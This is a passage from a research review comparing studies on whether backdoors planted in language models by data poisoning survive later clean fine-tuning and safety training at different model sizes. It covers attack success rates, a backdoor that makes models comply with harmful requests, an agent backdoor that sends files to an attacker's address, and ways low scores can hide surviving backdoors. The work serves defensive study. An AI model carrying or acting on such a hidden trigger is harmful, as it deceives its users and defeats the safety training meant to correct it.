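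The clean gradient may also be smaller when a model is already good at the clean task. Before clean training, the backdoored LLaMA scored 51% on film reviews, about the same as guessing, and full fine-tuning cut its ASR to 34%. On customer reviews it started at 75%, and its ASR stayed near 100%. BERT showed the opposite pattern, starting with higher accuracy on customer reviews than on film reviews (86% against 76%) but ending with a lower ASR (43% against 78%). The accuracy and ASR figures come from different training runs, so this is only a rough check. If the LLaMA pattern were general, larger models would tend to keep backdoors longer because they start out better at most tasks.

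Pretraining matters for a similar reason. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model was trained on 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on 14. A model trained this little still has a lot to learn, so its gradients on clean data are probably larger and may weaken a backdoor faster. That would bias the experiment against finding that larger models keep backdoors longer.

### Whether a small model can perform the behaviour

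The share of a backdoor that a model retains is informative only if the model could perform the planted behaviour before the later fine-tuning. Some behaviours need abilities that small models lack.

In a cross-lingual backdoor, an attacker poisons examples in one language and the planted behaviour also appears in others. The original study reported attack success rates (ASRs) generally above 90% in unpoisoned languages, using BLOOM 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. ASR rose substantially between the BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeated the test on models of 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters. It used 6,000 examples in English, Chinese and French and poisoned 200 in either English or Chinese. ASR was 0% in all 24 tests of transfer to another language.

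They suggest that the small models don't connect their languages closely enough for a behaviour to transfer. This is plausible, but some of the backdoors hardly worked even in the poisoned language. With English poison, the 3B model's ASR in English was at most 1%, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The original study also used different, more capable models, so the contrast between 0% and 90% can't be attributed to size alone.

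If small models never learned a backdoor that larger ones did, reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) after clean training would make the larger models appear to keep it better.

Larger models can also learn the trigger less precisely. In the survey's repeat of the agent attack, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, all five models reached 100% ASR. The 1B model performed the planted behaviour on only 5% of inputs without the trigger, but the 3B and 4B models did so on 70% to 100% of them. Clean training directly counteracts such a backdoor, because its examples show the model the right response to the inputs on which it misbehaves. So larger models might lose their backdoors faster because they learned the trigger badly.

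Zhan and colleagues have some evidence for this. Two variants of their 7B model that misfired on 87% and 99% of clean inputs lost their backdoors completely within one pass through the clean data. Both also had negative gradient overlap, so the misfiring may not have been the cause.

### Model families and ordinary forgetting

Models of similar size from different developers can respond in opposite ways to the same clean training. In another of the survey's experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 50 test requests that each model complied with.

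| Model | Without the trigger, before → after | With the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 78% → 70% | 84% → 86% |
| Llama 3B | 10% → 100% | 96% → 100% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 0% | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen 4B | 0% → 0% | 64% → 72% |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 0% | 56% → 6% |

The instruction-tuned Qwen lost most of its backdoor, while the instruction-tuned Llama lost none. The two versions of Qwen also differed greatly, although they have the same number of parameters. If a study used Qwen for one size and Llama for the next, the difference between families could easily look like an effect of size.

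The second row also shows how a high ASR can mislead. After the clean training, the 3B Llama complied with every triggered request, but it also complied with every request without the trigger. The backdoor no longer worked because the trigger made no difference, even though the model was more dangerous than before.

Model families also differ greatly in ordinary forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) post-trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on legal and medical data. They tested general abilities, including factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, on 28 benchmarks before and after post-training, and found no consistent link between model size and forgetting.

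The model families differed much more clearly. After SFT on legal data, factual knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% in Gemma and 4.3% in Llama, while Qwen stayed stable. But performance in languages other than English fell sharply in Llama and hardly changed in Gemma. The type of training also mattered. Under matched conditions, average scores fell by 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO.

There was no overall size trend, but the exceptions mostly favoured larger models. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models lost the most mathematical ability. However, Thede and colleagues express changes as a percentage of the original score, without subtracting what a model would get by guessing, which makes it harder to compare sizes, as it did for Luo and colleagues.

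Thede and colleagues did not test backdoors. Benchmarks measure abilities that a model uses constantly and that clean data often exercises, whereas a backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean data. Their results are mainly a reason not to assume that larger models forget less in general.

They also found that DPO made some models slightly less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The refusal measure fell by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the baseline b would therefore change during clean training, by an amount that depends on the model family.

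When Thede and colleagues used LoRA, higher ranks improved performance on the legal tasks but caused more forgetting. Rank therefore affects forgetting, even if Luong and Chen are right that it is not the main reason LoRA leaves backdoors in place.

### What a low ASR can hide

ASR measures a model's answers, which can change abruptly while the weights change gradually. Zhan and colleagues always take the most probable next token. Suppose the first token of the planted answer has a probability of 99%, and clean training lowers it to 51%. The model still gives the planted answer, so ASR does not change. If the probability then falls to 49% and another token rises to 51%, the planted answer disappears. This last step changes the model very little, but measured by ASR, the backdoor goes from fully intact to gone.

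Bouger and colleagues saw this kind of threshold when they removed one backdoor and watched the effect on others. They compared each model's internal activity with that of a model from which they had successfully removed the backdoor in question. ASR stayed high until the two were similar enough, then fell sharply. If two models of different sizes end up on opposite sides of such a threshold, their ASRs will greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

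Luong and Chen distinguish two ways an update can stop a backdoor from working. It can cancel the part of the weights that responds to the trigger, or it can leave that part in place and strengthen the response to the clean task until it outweighs the response to the trigger. With LoRA, removing the added weights restores the backdoored model. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so it is harder to tell what remains. Huang and colleagues found traces of a trigger in a model after removing its backdoor, and a backdoor in one of Cui and colleagues' models partly returned during further clean training.

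The test can also miss a surviving backdoor. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model issues a valid command with the right file and the attacker's exact address. This is a sensible test of whether the attack would work, but a model that tried to send the file to a slightly wrong address would count as clean.

Small tests can also miss a backdoor. A model that scores 0 out of 100, as the 3B model did in one of these tests, could still have a true rate of about 3.7%. At that rate, an attacker with 32 independent attempts would succeed about 70% of the time.

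A low ASR can also mean that the trigger now sets off a different behaviour, an outcome that Huang and colleagues call rerouting.

Researchers could check whether part of a backdoor remains by measuring the backdoor loss as well as ASR, and by testing whether the model relearns the behaviour faster than an unpoisoned one. No study appears to have compared these measures across model sizes, so it is unknown whether larger models retain more of a backdoor after its ASR reaches zero.

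### The main studies compared

The trend in the last column is the one that each study's own measure suggests, which is not always a trend in persistence.

| Study | Sizes | Stage of poisoning | Clean training afterwards | ASR before and after? | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal et al. (2023) | 1.3B–6B | After pretraining | Fine-tuning | Yes | One result for the whole range |
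| Hubinger and colleagues (2024) | Several | After pretraining | Safety training | Yes | Largest models kept backdoors best |
| Bowen and colleagues (2024) | 1.5B–72B | SFT | None | No | Larger models learned more from poison, but the trend for the backdoor was not significant |
| Fu and colleagues (2024) | 0.5B–32B | DPO | None | No | Mixed |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 0.6B–7B | Pretraining | SFT and DPO | After only | Upward for prompt leakage, unclear for the rest |
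| Souly and colleagues (2025) | 0.6B–13B | Pretraining | None in the size comparison | Before only | 250 documents enough at every size |
| Graf and colleagues (2026) | 65M–1.3B | Pretraining, without a trigger | SFT | Yes | Larger models lost a larger share |
| Cui and colleagues (2026) | 0.5B–1.5B | SFT | Two rounds of SFT | Yes | Smallest kept most at first, with little difference later |
| Sanderson and colleagues (2026) | 1.7B–8B | SFT | DPO or PPO | Yes | Near zero at every size |
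| Bouger and colleagues (2026) | 1B–8B | Mostly continued pretraining | 20 steps on web text | Yes | Not a comparison of sizes |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) | 1B–4B | SFT | 50 refusals | Yes | None, with large differences between families |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) | 7B–70B | After pretraining | Safety training | Yes | Almost complete survival in the largest models |
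| Zhan and colleagues (2026) | 3B–30B | After pretraining | SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes | Middle size kept most |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 0.6B–4B | Pretraining | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | No useful figure before SFT | Final ASR rose with size |

Among the recent studies, Hu and colleagues found the clearest upward trend with model size, and they found it with both of their triggers. With the rare string, the attack success rate after all post-training was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the 4B model reached 92.7%, so changing the trigger made as much difference as changing the size.

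Graf and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of size on persistence, but they tested planted beliefs that had no trigger, in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would use one family of ordinary dense models at about five sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with the same number of pretraining tokens per parameter. The backdoor would trigger a behaviour that the smallest model can easily perform, such as switching language. The researchers would give each model as many poisoned samples as it needed to reach the same backdoor loss, and check that the false triggering rates were also similar. Matching ASR alone would not be enough, as Zhan and colleagues' three models show.

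Every model would then undergo full fine-tuning on the same clean data in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of steps. An unpoisoned model of each size would go through the same training to provide the baseline b at every measurement. The researchers would record ASR, backdoor loss and gradient overlap after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps, because a final score alone could hide earlier differences if the curves cross or all end at zero.

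If the curves for all five sizes matched, the differences in earlier studies would probably come from how firmly each model had learned its backdoor, or from differences in the clean training. If larger models lost their backdoors more slowly and had a gradient overlap closer to zero, the overlap hypothesis would have its first real support. If they lost them more slowly but had the same overlap as smaller models, something else would have to explain the difference, perhaps how the gradients change later in training.

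The researchers could then change one factor at a time. They could repeat the experiment with LoRA to see whether it creates a size trend that full fine-tuning does not, and with data that opposes the planted behaviour to see whether larger models respond differently to corrective training. Using the same poison count at every size would show how much of a difference in final ASR comes from susceptibility.

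The main obstacle is chance variation between training runs. In Hu and colleagues' three runs at 1.7 billion parameters, ASR after SFT ranged from 29% to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Detecting a 20-point difference between two sizes with 80% power at the 5% significance level would then take 2 × 2.8² × 29² / 20² ≈ 33 runs per size. Matching the initial backdoor loss should reduce the variation, because some of it probably comes from planting. Even so, Hu and colleagues' three runs, or the single run common elsewhere, would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.
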